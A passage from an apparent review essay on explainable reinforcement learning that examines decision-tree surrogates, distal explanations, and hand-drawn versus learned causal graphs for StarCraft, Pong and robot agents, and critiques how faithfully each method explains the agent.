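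Learning the equations from the agent's own records doesn't solve this. The equations can reflect some of an agent's habits, but two agents that make the same moves throughout training leave the same records and so yield the same equations.

Watching the agent play doesn't reveal the difference either. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes another Pong agent, which beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time. The researchers first thought it was luring the opponent to one side before hitting the ball to the other. A map of which parts of the screen affected the agent's decisions suggested instead that little besides its own paddle mattered as the ball approached. Such maps can also mislead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out that the maps for the agents that follow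 the opponent highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would think the agents were using everything relevant.

Blüml and colleagues argue that only changing the game exposes this kind of shortcut. They tested agents on modified versions of 17 Atari games, most of them meant to be no harder for people than the originals. In one Pong variant, for example, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving toward the agent. They found that scores fell substantially for every learning algorithm, and they describe the agents as "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons".

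### A tree that imitates the agent

*Distal Explanations* answers the objection by adding a model of the agent's choices. While the agent trains, the program records each state and the action the agent took there, then trains a decision tree to predict the action from the state. This tree is the surrogate policy, a simple stand-in for a policy that is too complicated to read. An agent whose policy is already a decision tree doesn't need a surrogate.

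A decision tree consists of decision nodes, which each compare one variable with a threshold, and leaves, which each name an action. A large tree would give long explanations, so the program allows only as many leaves as the agent has actions. The StarCraft agent has four actions, so its tree has four leaves and three decision nodes. The diagram and worked examples in *Distal Explanations* imply the following rules:

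| Own units | Barracks | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2 or fewer | build barracks |
| 5 or fewer | more than 2 | build supply depot |
| 6 to 18 | any number | train marines |
| more than 18 | any number | attack |

Here every action has one leaf, but the limit on leaves doesn't guarantee that. A four-leaf tree could give "attack" two leaves and "build supply depot" none, especially if the agent seldom builds depots. If someone then asked about a depot, the program would have no path to read.

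To answer a "why" question, the program lists the variables on the path to the action's leaf. For building a supply depot, these are own units and barracks. To filter out variables that are causally irrelevant to the action, the program keeps only those that are also intermediate nodes on the action's causal chain. It then adds the reward nodes. Own units is the only intermediate node on the depot's chain, so the program drops barracks. In the printed example, the agent builds a depot because it has 4 units and its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

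The filter has removed the number of barracks, which is the more useful variable. In this tree, an agent with five units or fewer may construct either building, and the number of barracks determines which. The chain for building barracks also runs through own units, so the program would give exactly the same answer if the agent had built barracks.

In Pong, the same filter could hide the agent's shortcut of following the opponent's paddle. Even if a tree correctly showed this shortcut, the program would drop the paddle as irrelevant because it isn't on the path from the agent's move to a returned ball. But viewers most need to know about an irrelevant variable when the agent relies on it. The explanation would also still give returning the ball as the agent's goal, because the goal comes from the graph and not from the tree.

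The printed example has two smaller faults. The accompanying text gives barracks as the variable that the tree and the chain share, but the definition and the example both give own units. The example also gives the agent 4 units and 1 barracks. In that state the surrogate tree builds barracks, so the program is explaining the choice of a depot where the tree would not build one.

### Crossing a threshold to answer "why not?"

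For a "why not" question, the program looks for a small change to the state that would change the tree's choice. It works as follows:

1. Find the decision nodes on the path to the action that the agent took.
2. Starting with the node nearest the leaf, move the threshold by a small amount, 0.01 in the example, and give the variable this new value in the current state.
3. Run the tree on the altered state and record the decision nodes on the path to its new choice.
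4. Do the same for the other nodes on the original path.
5. Keep the recorded variables that are also intermediate nodes on the foil's causal chain, and contrast their actual and altered values. Add the reward nodes.

In the published case, the agent has 3 barracks and builds a supply depot, and a viewer asks why it did not build barracks. The nearest decision node checks whether there are more than 2 barracks. The program moves the threshold to 1.99 and replaces the 3 in the state with 1.99. The tree then returns "build barracks", and the explanation contrasts 3 barracks with 1.99.

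The figure of 1.99 barracks effectively means two, so the explanation is that the agent already had three barracks and would have built another if it had only two. This is a much better answer than the first model's, which cited the number of depots whatever the foil was, because it identifies the state in which the agent would have made the other choice and uses a variable that the foil changes.

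However, the definition doesn't quite produce barracks alone. Under the definition, the program should compare the tree's variables with the intermediate nodes on the foil's chain. That chain starts at barracks, so barracks is the head node and own units is the only intermediate node. Taken literally, the definition gives own units, which has the same value in both cases. Counting the head node as well gives both variables. To get barracks alone, the program must count the head node and then drop the variable that hasn't changed, which is the difference condition again.

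The larger problem is that the search for a changed state never uses the foil. Suppose the agent has 4 units and 3 barracks, builds a depot, and the viewer asks why it didn't attack. The program tries 1.99 barracks, for which the tree selects building barracks, and 5.01 units, for which it selects training marines. It never reaches "attack", which requires more than 18 units. Repeating the small shift until the tree selected "attack" would fix this, but the published steps don't include that. The final comparison would still fail because the chain for attacking has no intermediate nodes, leaving only the rewards.

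Changing one variable at a time also misses some foils. If the agent attacks when it has 20 units and 3 barracks, the tree would output "build barracks" only if both numbers were lower.

A simpler method would start at the foil's leaf and report which conditions on the path to it the current state fails. The path to "attack" requires more than 18 units and the agent has 4, so the program would answer that the agent attacks only with more than 18 units. For "build barracks", it would check whether the agent has at most 5 units and at most 2 barracks. If an action had several leaves, the program could use the one that needed the fewest changes to the current state. This would take almost no computation with a tree this small.

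### How well the tree predicts the agent

*Distal Explanations* tests the tree on the same six tasks as the first model, again using task prediction. For each task, the table compares the tree's result with the best of the three equation-based results. The last column shows the results for a tree with no limit on the number of leaves.

| Task | Best equations (%) | Limited tree (%) | Difference (points) | Unlimited tree (%) |
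|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0 | 96.8 | +10.8 | 97.1 |
| MountainCar | 69.7 | 88.7 | +19.0 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 74.2 | 82.4 | +8.2 | 86.2 |
| LunarLander | 72.1 | 72.8 | +0.7 | 72.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9 | 68.0 | +11.1 | 69.3 |
| StarCraft | 94.7 | 97.4 | +2.7 | 86.0 |

The limited tree beats the equations in every task, sometimes by a wide margin. In CartPole, it has just two leaves and predicts nearly 97% of the agent's pushes from a single threshold on one variable.

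This isn't a fair comparison of two ways to explain an agent, though, because the tree is trained on the agent's choices and then tested on predicting more of them. The equations are trained to predict state variables, and the largest-gap rule that turns their predictions into actions was never fitted to the agent's choices. The result mostly shows that training a program on an agent's choices helps it predict more of them.

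A fairer test would give both models the same training, for instance by training a classifier to predict the agent's action from the gaps that the equations produce and comparing it with the tree. If the classifier did as well as the tree, the equations would contain the information needed to predict the agent, and the problem would be the largest-gap rule. The tree also needs the baseline that was missing for the equations, a program that always names the agent's most common action. *ReShap* (2026), a recent method for building surrogates, shows why this baseline matters. In two Atari games, one agent's recorded play contained only one action, so a surrogate could match it perfectly by always naming that action.

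In LunarLander, a tree trained on the agent's choices barely beats a rule that didn't use them as training examples. Removing the limit on leaves adds only 0.1 points, so the tree's small size isn't the main problem. The agent's choice of engine may depend on combinations of speed, angle and position, which a tree handles poorly because each decision node looks at one variable at a time. The training data may also contribute, since they were collected while the agent was still learning and its policy was changing.

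The training data could also explain why the unlimited tree is more than 11 points less accurate than the limited one in StarCraft. A tree that grows until every leaf contains only one action will fit the agent's early mistakes and random exploration as well as the behavior it eventually learned. *Distal Explanations* concludes that limiting the leaves hardly affects accuracy, but in this task the limit improved it considerably.

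The table measures the prediction accuracy of the tree alone, without the causal graph, so it doesn't test the other parts of the method. According to its introduction, the paper also evaluates the counterfactuals, but the results cover only task prediction. A tree could predict the next action well and still be wrong about which change in the state would lead to a different action.

The printed StarCraft tree has a fault that measuring its accuracy would not reveal. With five units or fewer, it builds only barracks and depots, but in the causal graph only training marines changes the number of its own units. If the tree played the game itself from an empty base, it would build three barracks and then depots forever. It can still predict a trained agent well, because the agent will already have more than five units at most steps in the test. The printed tree may be simplified for the example,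 but it shows that a tree can predict an agent's individual actions without having a strategy that works.

Later research often checks this by letting the surrogate play. *ReShap* reports both the surrogate's score in the game and how often it agrees with the agent. But a good score doesn't show that the surrogate is faithful either. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) selected a decision tree for a user study partly because the tree had outperformed the original agent. A tree that outperforms the agent must sometimes choose differently, so it is a questionable guide to the agent's reasons. The 30 participants had to work out which action the tree would choose. Their accuracy shows how readable the tree was, but doesn't test whether they understood the agent.

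### Whether the tree's thresholds are the agent's reasons

When the program answers that the agent would have built barracks if it had two instead of three, the program has checked this only on the tree. The answer is true of the agent only if the agent and the tree would make the same choice in that situation.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes a surrogate that agrees with the original model on a finite set of examples from one that gives the same output for every possible input. The second kind shows exactly what the model would do in an altered state. Such surrogates exist for some models. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, can always be converted into a single tree that behaves identically, though the survey notes that even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a forest is computationally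 hard. The agents here mostly use neural networks, and *Distal Explanations* measures agreement only on the states the agent visited.

A tree with high average accuracy can still be wrong in the states that matter for an explanation. At 97.4% accuracy, it makes about 26 wrong predictions in 1,000 steps. If the agent had to choose between a third barracks and a depot at only 20 of the 1,000 steps, the tree could be wrong at all 20.

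Correlated variables are an even harder problem. In normal games of Pong, a tree that splits on the ball's height would predict the agent's moves about as well as one that splits on the opponent's height, because the two heights are almost the same. A few pixels of noise could determine which tree the training procedure produces. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) shows that the agent picks the correct move when the opponent is visible, but moves down and misses when the opponent is hidden and the ball is in the same place. A tree based on the ball's height would predict the wrong move here, even if it had scored well on the recorded games.

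The threshold of two barracks could likewise be a stand-in for another variable. Barracks, workers and depots all accumulate as a game goes on. The agent might switch to depots because it has many workers, but the tree would split on barracks if that happened to divide the records slightly better.

An explanation can also match an agent's output without computing it in the same way. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies robots that write out their reasoning before acting, distinguishes behavioral from mechanistic faithfulness. Researchers can assess behavioral faithfulness from recorded behavior. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the stated reasoning help produce the action, and checking it takes controlled interventions. A surrogate tree has at most behavioral faithfulness, since the agent's network contains no node that compares the number of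 barracks with 2. That is enough for many viewers, because someone who wants to predict the agent needs to know that it builds barracks when it has two or fewer, not how the network arrives at that.

Even so, the tree's sharp thresholds can misrepresent how an agent behaves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a tree to imitate an agent that balances a pole on a cart by applying a continuously adjustable force. The tree's forces closely matched the agent's on the same states. But when each controlled the cart, the agent made fine, continuous adjustments while the tree switched rapidly between a few fixed forces. An explanation based on the tree would wrongly describe the agent as changing its action abruptly at some angle.

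The practical remedy is to run the agent's own policy on the altered state, here with 2 barracks. The program should use a whole number, since we learn little about states that can occur from the network's response to 1.99 barracks. If the agent still builds a depot, the threshold wasn't its reason. If it builds barracks, the "why not" answer is correct for this state, even though the tree may be wrong elsewhere. This check requires one extra run of the network per answer.

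Another option is to build an agent that needs no surrogate. Delfosse and colleagues designed agents that first turn the screen into readable quantities, such as the vertical distance between a paddle and the ball, and then choose an action with a decision tree. The tree's thresholds are part of how the agent decides. The researchers discovered the shortcut in Pong this way, and they fixed it by removing the quantities that involved the opponent's position. In nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as ordinary deep networks or better. However, someone has to choose the readable quantities in advance, and the method doesn't help with an agent that already exists.

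### Opportunity chains

An accurate explanation of the agent's choice is still incomplete if it covers only the present state. A supply depot helps the agent only through later actions, which the first model's explanations leave out.

The psychologist Denis Hilton and his colleagues use the term opportunity chain for a sequence in which A enables B and B causes C. In the example from *Distal Explanations*, water from a storm makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident that the water alone would not have caused. Hilton and colleagues distinguish this from four other types of causal chain: temporal, coincidental, unfolding and pre-emptive.

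For an agent, the enabling event is the present action. Building barracks enables the agent to train marines, and training marines enlarges its army. *Distal Explanations* calls the later action, training marines, the distal action. This reverses the usual meaning in psychology, where a distal cause is one far back in the past, such as the storm that led to an accident. An agent's move is explained by what the agent will do next.

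The case for including distal actions rests partly on a study in which people wrote their own explanations of agents. Thirty participants, recruited online, watched recordings of agents playing StarCraft II. Ten saw only the play with a description. Another ten also got explanations in the style of Khan and colleagues, which link actions to states, and the other ten got causal explanations from Madumal and colleagues' first model. In each of eight rounds, participants then watched new play, predicted the agent's next action, and wrote their own explanation, for a total of 240 explanations.

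In a thematic analysis, the researchers divided the explanations into short pieces and coded each piece by the concept it expressed. The most frequent codes were actions and features of the state, such as the number of depots. The third most frequent was "temporal", which the researchers interpret as references to actions the agent would take later. For example, one participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers and attack. Participants in all three groups used causal language, including the group that had received no explanations.

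This is reasonable evidence that people think of an agent's actions as steps toward later ones, but it is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction says that the explanations "predominantly" referred to a future action, yet two other codes were more common than the temporal code. The temporal code also covers any reference to time, so its frequency doesn't measure how often participants mentioned distal actions. The example given for it, a participant's remark that the agent will want to train marines "right away" to have an army "quickly", is partly about speed.

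The design also encouraged people to write about the future. Participants had to predict the agent's next action on the same page where they wrote their explanation, so many of them were probably explaining their prediction. Someone asked only why the agent built a depot might have written more about the present state. A better test would ask some participants to explain an action without predicting anything, and see whether they still mentioned what came next.

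### Predicting the distal action

A model-free agent has no list of which actions make others possible, so the program has to estimate the distal action from the agent's past behavior. It uses a small recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. The network has a hidden layer of 10 units. It takes a series of states and actions and predicts one distal action and the total reward expected from it. The training sequences end in the last action of a causal chain, which in StarCraft is always an attack. The correct answer for each training example is the next action the agent took that lies on the chain.

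The program accepts the network's prediction only if the action appears on the causal chain of the present action. A minimally complete distal explanation then has three parts:

(R = r, X_con = x_con, a_d)

R = r gives the reward nodes, X_con = x_con gives the contrast from the decision tree, and a_d is the distal action.

*Distal Explanations* defines the distal action as the one that depends most on the present action, but the network learns which action tends to come next, and the two can differ. Yu and colleagues' agent, for example, built more supply depots when it already had seven. If such an agent then trained marines, the network would learn that marines follow depots, and the prediction would fit the causal graph because the depot's chain includes training marines. The explanation would then be that the depots enabled the marines, even if there had already been plenty of room for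 them. Checking that the depots enabled the marines would require testing whether the agent could have trained them without the new depots.

The definition also doesn't exclude the present action. An agent usually trains many marines in a row, and "train marines" can lie on its own chain if the arrow that starts the chain counts as part of it. The program could then generate the explanation that the agent trained marines to enable training marines. The paper also doesn't report how often the network's predictions are right, so readers shouldn't assume that the tree's accuracy figures cover the distal action.

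The paper's example of a full distal explanation has the agent training marines with 10 units, and a viewer asks why it did not build barracks. The program's two methods give these answers, in substance:

- **From the causal model:** training marines is more desirable because it gives the agent more units, and the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings.
- **From the distal model:** the agent has fewer units than the optimal number, 18, so it is more desirable to train marines to enable an attack, with the same goal.

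The distal answer is more informative because it includes both a number and a plan. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the causal answer, which comes from the definition for plain "why" questions rather than the contrastive one that Madumal and colleagues had designed for questions like this.

The number 18 is also the wrong one for a question about barracks. According to the paper, the contrast in this case is between 10 units and 5, and the tree does switch between training marines and constructing buildings at 5. The definition doesn't include 18, which is the tree's threshold between training marines and attacking, so that number explains why the agent hasn't attacked yet.

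Under the tree's rules, an agent with five units builds barracks only if it has at most two barracks, and otherwise builds a depot. The example doesn't give the number of barracks, so it's unclear whether changing the number of units to five would produce the foil.

Calling 18 "optimal" is also unjustified. It is the number of units at which a tree imitating the agent starts to predict attacks. If the agent attacked too early, the threshold would be lower, and the same template would still produce the word "optimal". Using the word confuses what the agent does with what would be good, and the surrogate policy was meant to remove that confusion.

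"Enable" is similarly ambiguous. Building barracks makes it possible to train marines. Having more marines changes whether the agent chooses to attack, since the tree predicts an attack only above 18 units, but the game already allows an attack with 10. A viewer who wants to predict the agent can use either fact, but a viewer learning the game could wrongly conclude that the rules forbid attacking with 10 units.

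If the agent has at most two barracks and its policy passes the test at both thresholds, a more accurate answer would be: "The agent trained marines rather than building barracks because it has 10 units, and it builds barracks only when it has five or fewer. It usually attacks once it has more than 18."

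## Where the causal graph comes from

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* trains a decision tree and a recurrent network on the agent's records, but takes the goals and causal chains from an action influence graph that a person draws. Mistakes in the graph therefore carry over into the explanation.

### What one arrow changes

Suppose someone leaves only the arrow from supply depots to own units out of the StarCraft graph, so that depots has no outgoing arrows. Madumal and colleagues define a reward node as any variable without outgoing arrows. If a viewer asks why the agent built a depot, the search therefore starts and ends at depots, which is both the head node and the reward node. The template would produce the reply that the agent built a depot to have more depots, because its goal is to have more depots.

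Removing the arrow from depots to units also changes the forecasts. In the invented equation own units = 2 + 8 × depots + 6 × barracks, a second depot adds eight units. If the arrow is missing, the equation can use only barracks, so a second depot adds nothing. A viewer who asks why the agent built barracks rather than a depot would then wrongly conclude that depots don't add units.

A false arrow can do as much damage. If someone adds an arrow from barracks to depots, the program will explain building barracks as a way to get depots. The fitted equation probably wouldn't expose the mistake, since the numbers of barracks and depots both rise during a game.

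In StarCraft II, a player needs a depot before building barracks, but the graph that Madumal and colleagues published has no arrow from depots to barracks. Suppose an agent with no buildings builds a depot, and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks. The right answer is that it couldn't without a depot, but no path in the graph leads to that answer.

### The case for drawing it by hand

Madumal and colleagues argue that a person can easily state which variable affects which, and that data can then test those assumptions. The first claim is convincing for a small task, since anyone who has played the game knows that barracks produce marines and not the reverse. Data are a less reliable guide to the direction of an effect, because when two numbers rise together, an equation that calculates barracks from marines may fit as well as one that calculates marines from barracks.

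The second half is a promise that the paper doesn't keep, since it tests only the equations and not the graph.

Drawing the graph by hand, which Madumal and colleagues admit is a weakness, also takes much more work as the number of variables grows. Nine variables make 72 ordered pairs, and with four actions that gives 288 possible labeled arrows, of which the StarCraft graph uses 12. Two hundred variables would make 39,800 pairs before counting actions, and the research interface to StarCraft II offers hundreds of actions.

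### Learning the graph from the agent's records

Yu and colleagues replace the person with a statistical test. Their program starts from a list of state, action and outcome variables. State variables describe the situation, action variables describe what the agent does, and outcome variables record events that the next state doesn't show, such as a crash. The marine-building task has six state variables (workers, marines, barracks, depots, money and game time), one action variable (what to build, if anything) and no outcome variables. LunarLander with continuous engines has seven state variables, two action variables (the throttles) and three outcome variables (fuel cost, whether the lander crashed, and whether it is at rest). The user also supplies a formula that calculates the reward from these variables.

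Every arrow runs from an input (a state or action variable at the current step) to an output (a state variable at the next step, or an outcome). Inputs come before outputs, so the direction of each arrow is already known, and the program only has to determine which arrows exist. The marine task has 7 inputs and 6 outputs, so there are 42 possible arrows to check.

For each pair, the program runs a conditional independence test. It keeps the arrow from input uᵢ to output vⱼ if the two remain dependent once all the other inputs are held fixed:

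uᵢ → vⱼ exactly when uᵢ and vⱼ are dependent given u₋ᵢ

where u₋ᵢ stands for every input except uᵢ.

Holding the other variables fixed removes coincidences. Over a whole game, game time predicts the number of depots very well. But among records in which the agent has three depots, enough money and everything else equal, and builds one more, the next number is four whether game time is 140 or 600, so time gets no arrow to depots. The arrow from depots to barracks stays, because attempts to build barracks have different results with no depots than with one. Yu and colleagues' program found this dependency, which the hand-drawn graph lacks.

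The test has a strictness threshold, η. A smaller η keeps fewer arrows, which makes the graph easier to read and its predictions less accurate. (One sentence in the paper reverses this relationship, but the proof in its appendix is correct.) Yu and colleagues used 0.05 for the LunarLander explanations and 0.15 for the marine task.

At this point there is one graph for all actions together. To find out which arrows matter under a particular action, the program uses attention weights. Each output variable has its own small neural network, which predicts it from its parents, the inputs with arrows into it. The network gives each parent state variable a weight, and one more weight goes to the action itself:

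αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σ exp(kₘ · q))

The network calculates the vector q from the action, while kᵢ is a vector that it learns once for each state variable. The sum runs over all the parent state variables, and the 1 in the denominator belongs to the action. The weights add up to 1 and depend only on the action, not on the current state. These invented weights are for predicting the next number of barracks:

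| Input | Agent builds barracks | Agent builds a marine |
|---|---|---|
| Barracks now | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Depots | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Money | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| The action | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The program drops every state variable whose weight is at or below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, depots and money count as causes of the number of barracks when the agent builds barracks, and only the existing barracks count when it builds a marine. This produces an action influence model without splitting the records by action. The weights are a rough guide because each one multiplies a quantity that the network has also learned, so a small weight on a large quantity can still affect the result.

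The causal chain comes from unrolling this model:

1. Start from the current state and the action in question, which can be a or b.
2. Simulate the most likely next state, let the agent's policy choose the next action, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
3. Draw a copy of every variable for every step, with the arrows that pass the cutoff under that step's action. At the first step, leave out arrows into any variable that the agent's choice can't affect, such as game time.
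4. Keep every path from the starting state to the rewards the listener cares about.

Comparing the chains for a and b then gives the contrastive explanation. Generating a chain is almost instant, but finding the graph takes most of the computation, which grows as n³ × N log N for n variables and N records.

### What the test takes for granted

A person still has to choose the variables. Yu and colleagues reduced the hundreds of variables in the StarCraft interface to six because testing them all was intractable, and they consider the need for a known set of variables a weakness of the method. Simple hand-written rules handle details such as where to put a building.

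They also assume that, given the inputs, each output is independent of the others. This rules out arrows between two variables at the same step. The assumption is false if an order to build a depot sometimes fails by chance, because the missing depot and the unspent money then result from the same failure.

The last assumption is faithfulness, which means two variables look independent only when the graph implies it, not by coincidence. Under these assumptions, Yu and colleagues prove that the test finds exactly the right parents, whatever policy produced the records.

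The theorem doesn't cover policies that violate faithfulness, such as one that always takes the same action in the same state. Once the state is held fixed, only one action remains, so the test has nothing to compare and detects no effect of actions on anything. For LunarLander, Yu and colleagues added noise to the trained policy while they collected 150,000 records.

### How well the learned graph did

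Accuracy was measured in an artificial environment with known equations, five state variables and four actions. The environment includes misleading correlations. For example, one variable drifts upward by itself and another rises by an amount that depends on the action, so the two are strongly correlated although neither affects the other.

| Method | Dependencies recovered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
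| One graph for all actions, then attention weights | 99.3 |
| A separate graph for each action | 97.0 |
| Attention weights alone | 90.0 |

Five inputs, five outputs and four actions make 100 possible dependencies, of which the equations contain 26. If the score counts every possible dependency equally, a method that predicted no dependencies would get 74%. By that measure, attention alone made about ten mistakes, separate graphs made three, and the full method made fewer than one on average. The full method is a clear improvement, but it was tested here on a very small problem.

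In the marine task, attention alone gave game time a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots. This led to the explanation that building depots brings their number to 4 because the game time is 140. In the tested graph, game time affected only later game time. This task has no equivalent accuracy score; Yu and colleagues checked the chain against the rules of the game.

They also used the model to train agents in CartPole, two versions of LunarLander, and the marine task. In all four, agents trained with the sparse causal model, which limits each prediction to a few causes, did almost as well as agents trained with dense models that use every input. Compared with agents trained without a model, they learned much faster in CartPole and in LunarLander with on/off engines, and reached higher rewards in the marine task. In LunarLander with continuous engines, the final rewards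 were similar but training was steadier.

Yu and colleagues argue that using the same model to train an agent and explain it makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This argument has some merit, because the agent learned partly from consequences that the model simulated. However, their model, like Madumal and colleagues' first one, does not describe how the policy chooses actions.

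### The missing arrow from workers to money

In StarCraft II, workers collect minerals, so more workers bring in more money. But the learned graph for the marine task has no arrow from workers to money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to too little evidence in the records, because the agent rarely tried building more workers.

This is a serious problem for "why not" questions. Suppose a player asks why the agent built a depot rather than a worker. In the simulated future, the worker costs money and never earns any back, so the program would answer, in effect, that a worker isn't worth the price. In fact, the agent has rarely observed whether a worker is worth it.

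The agent's training could have preserved the mistake. The agent learned the marine task partly from experience simulated with the model. If the model has no arrow from workers to money, simulated workers earn nothing, and the agent learns to avoid building them. It then produces few records with extra workers, so the next test is unlikely to find the missing arrow. Yu and colleagues don't check whether this happened. If it did, "workers brought no money in the model it learned from" would correctly explain why the agent avoided building workers, even though workers do earn money in the game.

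The model is most accurate for what the agent does often. This limitation affects "why not" questions more than others, because they ask about an action b that the agent didn't take, and a trained agent may almost never take b in that kind of state.

A missing arrow is also easy to overinterpret. In LunarLander, the test found no causes for whether the lander was at rest. Yu and colleagues say that the policy gave too few opportunities to reveal them, then conclude that coming to rest isn't an important consideration for the agent. That doesn't follow, because an event could be important to the agent even if it rarely appears in the agent's records.

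Letting the agent act at random for a while before the tests would help, if that is safe. The program could also report how many records of b it had in similar states. A person could also add the arrow by hand. This fits Bareinboim and colleagues' description of causal inference as combining data with knowledge of the environment to answer questions that the data alone don't cover. But the arrow would still need an equation, and its numbers would have to be estimated from the same few records.

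Combining hand-drawn arrows with arrows from the test looks better than using either alone. In the StarCraft graph, the test found that barracks need a depot, which the people who drew the graph had missed. But it didn't find that workers earn money, an arrow any player could have added.

### A graph of strategy instead of single actions

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object to tying arrows to actions at all. They work on MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for research, in which each side commands many units at once. Each type of unit can do only certain things, so an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base is present whenever they are destroying it. This tells a viewer little beyond what is already on the screen. The objection also applies to the StarCraft graph, where eight of the twelve arrows are tied to attacking.

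The graph connects features that experts choose, in this case the number of units of each type on each side. These counts greatly simplify the raw state, which is a 16 × 16 map with 27 features per cell, or 6,912 numbers. The program replays games and stores the counts each time they change. For every ordered pair of features, it fits a model made of many small regression trees to predict the change in the second feature from the first and all the others. It then compares the predictions for two values of the first feature, the supposed cause, and keeps the arrow from the first to the second if the middle 95% of the estimated effects lies entirely above or entirely below zero.

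Zhang and colleagues present this as needing much less computation than independence tests, growing as n² instead of n^(k+2), where k is the largest number of neighbors any variable has. The comparison is unfair to Yu and colleagues, because the larger figure applies to methods that search for the right set of variables to hold fixed. Yu and colleagues hold all the others fixed and run one test per pair, so their number of tests also grows roughly as n². The n² for the regression trees includes only the number of models to fit, not the computation needed to fit each one.

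The method has the same weakness as Yu and colleagues' test, because it assumes that the chosen features include everything that affects both a cause and its effect. A list of unit counts may not meet this assumption, since it omits where the units are. Zhang and colleagues report faithful explanations on four benchmark tasks. But because the arrows are no longer associated with actions, the graph is better suited to a question such as "why does it build so many ranged units?" than to "why did it build a depot rather than barracks just now?"

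A model can predict accurately and still have the wrong causes, so the arrows in its causal graph need separate testing. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an experiment in which a program learns a model of the next state alongside the policy, then explains decisions by how sensitive the next state is to each variable. Its predictions correlate with the real next states at about 0.997, and its explanations vary 82% less between similar states than randomly generated ones. Random explanations are a very weak baseline, and neither figure shows that the model has the right causes.

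### Robots whose decisions have a known structure

Some controllers remove half of the problem of finding a causal graph. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) explains the decisions of robots that run on a behavior tree, a structure that engineers write by hand and can read. The robot regularly sends a signal, called a tick, from the root of the tree down to its leaves. A leaf either checks a condition or carries out an action, and returns success, failure or "still running". Sequence and fallback nodes both run their children from left to right, but a sequence node continues only while each child succeeds, and a fallback node continues only while each child fails.

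These rules are already causal. In a sequence, for example, the second child runs only if the first succeeded. Love and colleagues' program therefore builds this part of the graph automatically. For each node of the tree, it creates one variable for whether the node ran and another for what it returned. Each action node also gets a third variable for what it decided. Engineers specify which state variables each leaf reads and changes, and how the state variables affect one another. The program makes separate copies of a variable for different moments, so that a robot can change a value it has just read without creating a loop in the graph.

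A question has the form "why A and not B?", where A and B are different values of the same variable. The program answers it by search:

1. Restore the situation at the moment in question from a stored record.
2. Keep only the variables that lead to the one in question.
3. Change one of them to another value and recalculate everything after it. If the result is B, record the change as an explanation.
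4. If no single change produces B, try two changes at once, then three, up to a limit.

One example is a robot that runs memory exercises. It shows a person a sequence of symbols, the person repeats it wrongly, and the robot ends the task. A caregiver asks why it ended the task rather than repeating the sequence. The program answers that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. The caregiver can then ask why frustration was 0.8, and the program can trace the causes back into earlier ticks.

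This search, unlike the one in *Distal Explanations*, stops only when it reaches the foil. It also works well on the toy depot agent, which builds a depot when it can afford one and detects at least two of three signs of crowding. When all three signs are present, no single change would make the agent build barracks, so the search moves on to pairs of changes and finds the same three answers as Miller's definition. The absurd answer about having 200 minerals rather than 300 never appears, because changing the money alone doesn't change the decision. The thresholds come from the robot itself, whereas a surrogate tree only estimates them.

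To test the program, Love and colleagues changed one starting variable, ran the robot again, and asked about the first difference in its behavior. The program passed if its explanations included the changed variable.

| Test | Comparisons | Behavior differed | Changed variable found | Average time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 1,800 | 687 | 687 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
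| Memory exercise | 200 | 196 | 196 | 0.52 | 1.30 |

The memory exercise has a tree of 33 nodes and 26 state variables. These become a causal model with 177 nodes and 406 arrows, which would be tedious to draw by hand.

The perfect score was expected. The changed variable caused the difference, so changing it back must restore the original behavior, and a search that tries every single change will find it unless the search has a bug. The test does show that the search is fast enough to use in conversation, but also that it can return too many explanations. The memory exercise produced an average of 9.7 explanations per question and as many as 37, and a caregiver would need someone to choose among them.

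The test also gives the program a correct model of the user, which engineers would otherwise have to supply. Love and colleagues discuss what happens when that model is incomplete. If the engineers forget that confusion lowers engagement, the program can still cite low engagement as a reason but can never trace it to confusion. So the part of the graph that covers the world outside the controller still has the old problem of being drawn by hand. The method also requires a deterministic controller and environment. A trained neural network has no readable tree to start from, so the method doesn't work for most reinforcement-learning agents.

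### A simulator in place of a graph

In traffic, even the list of relevant variables changes from one minute to the next. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, give three reasons not to use a structural causal model in this setting. It is hard to include every influence and keep the model readable, the model may grow too large, and someone may have to rebuild it whenever the situation changes. Their method, CEMA, explains a self-driving car's decisions without a fixed graph. It needs only a simulator that can produce many plausible continuations of a traffic scene.

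Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. The program works as follows:

1. Go back to a moment before the lane change.
2. Simulate many continuations from there. In some the car changes lanes, and in others it doesn't.
3. For each part of the car's reward, such as travel time or collisions, subtract the average without the lane change from the average with it. The largest difference gives the purpose.
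4. Train a simple classifier to predict from the other vehicles' behavior whether the car changes lanes. The features with the most weight give the outside causes.

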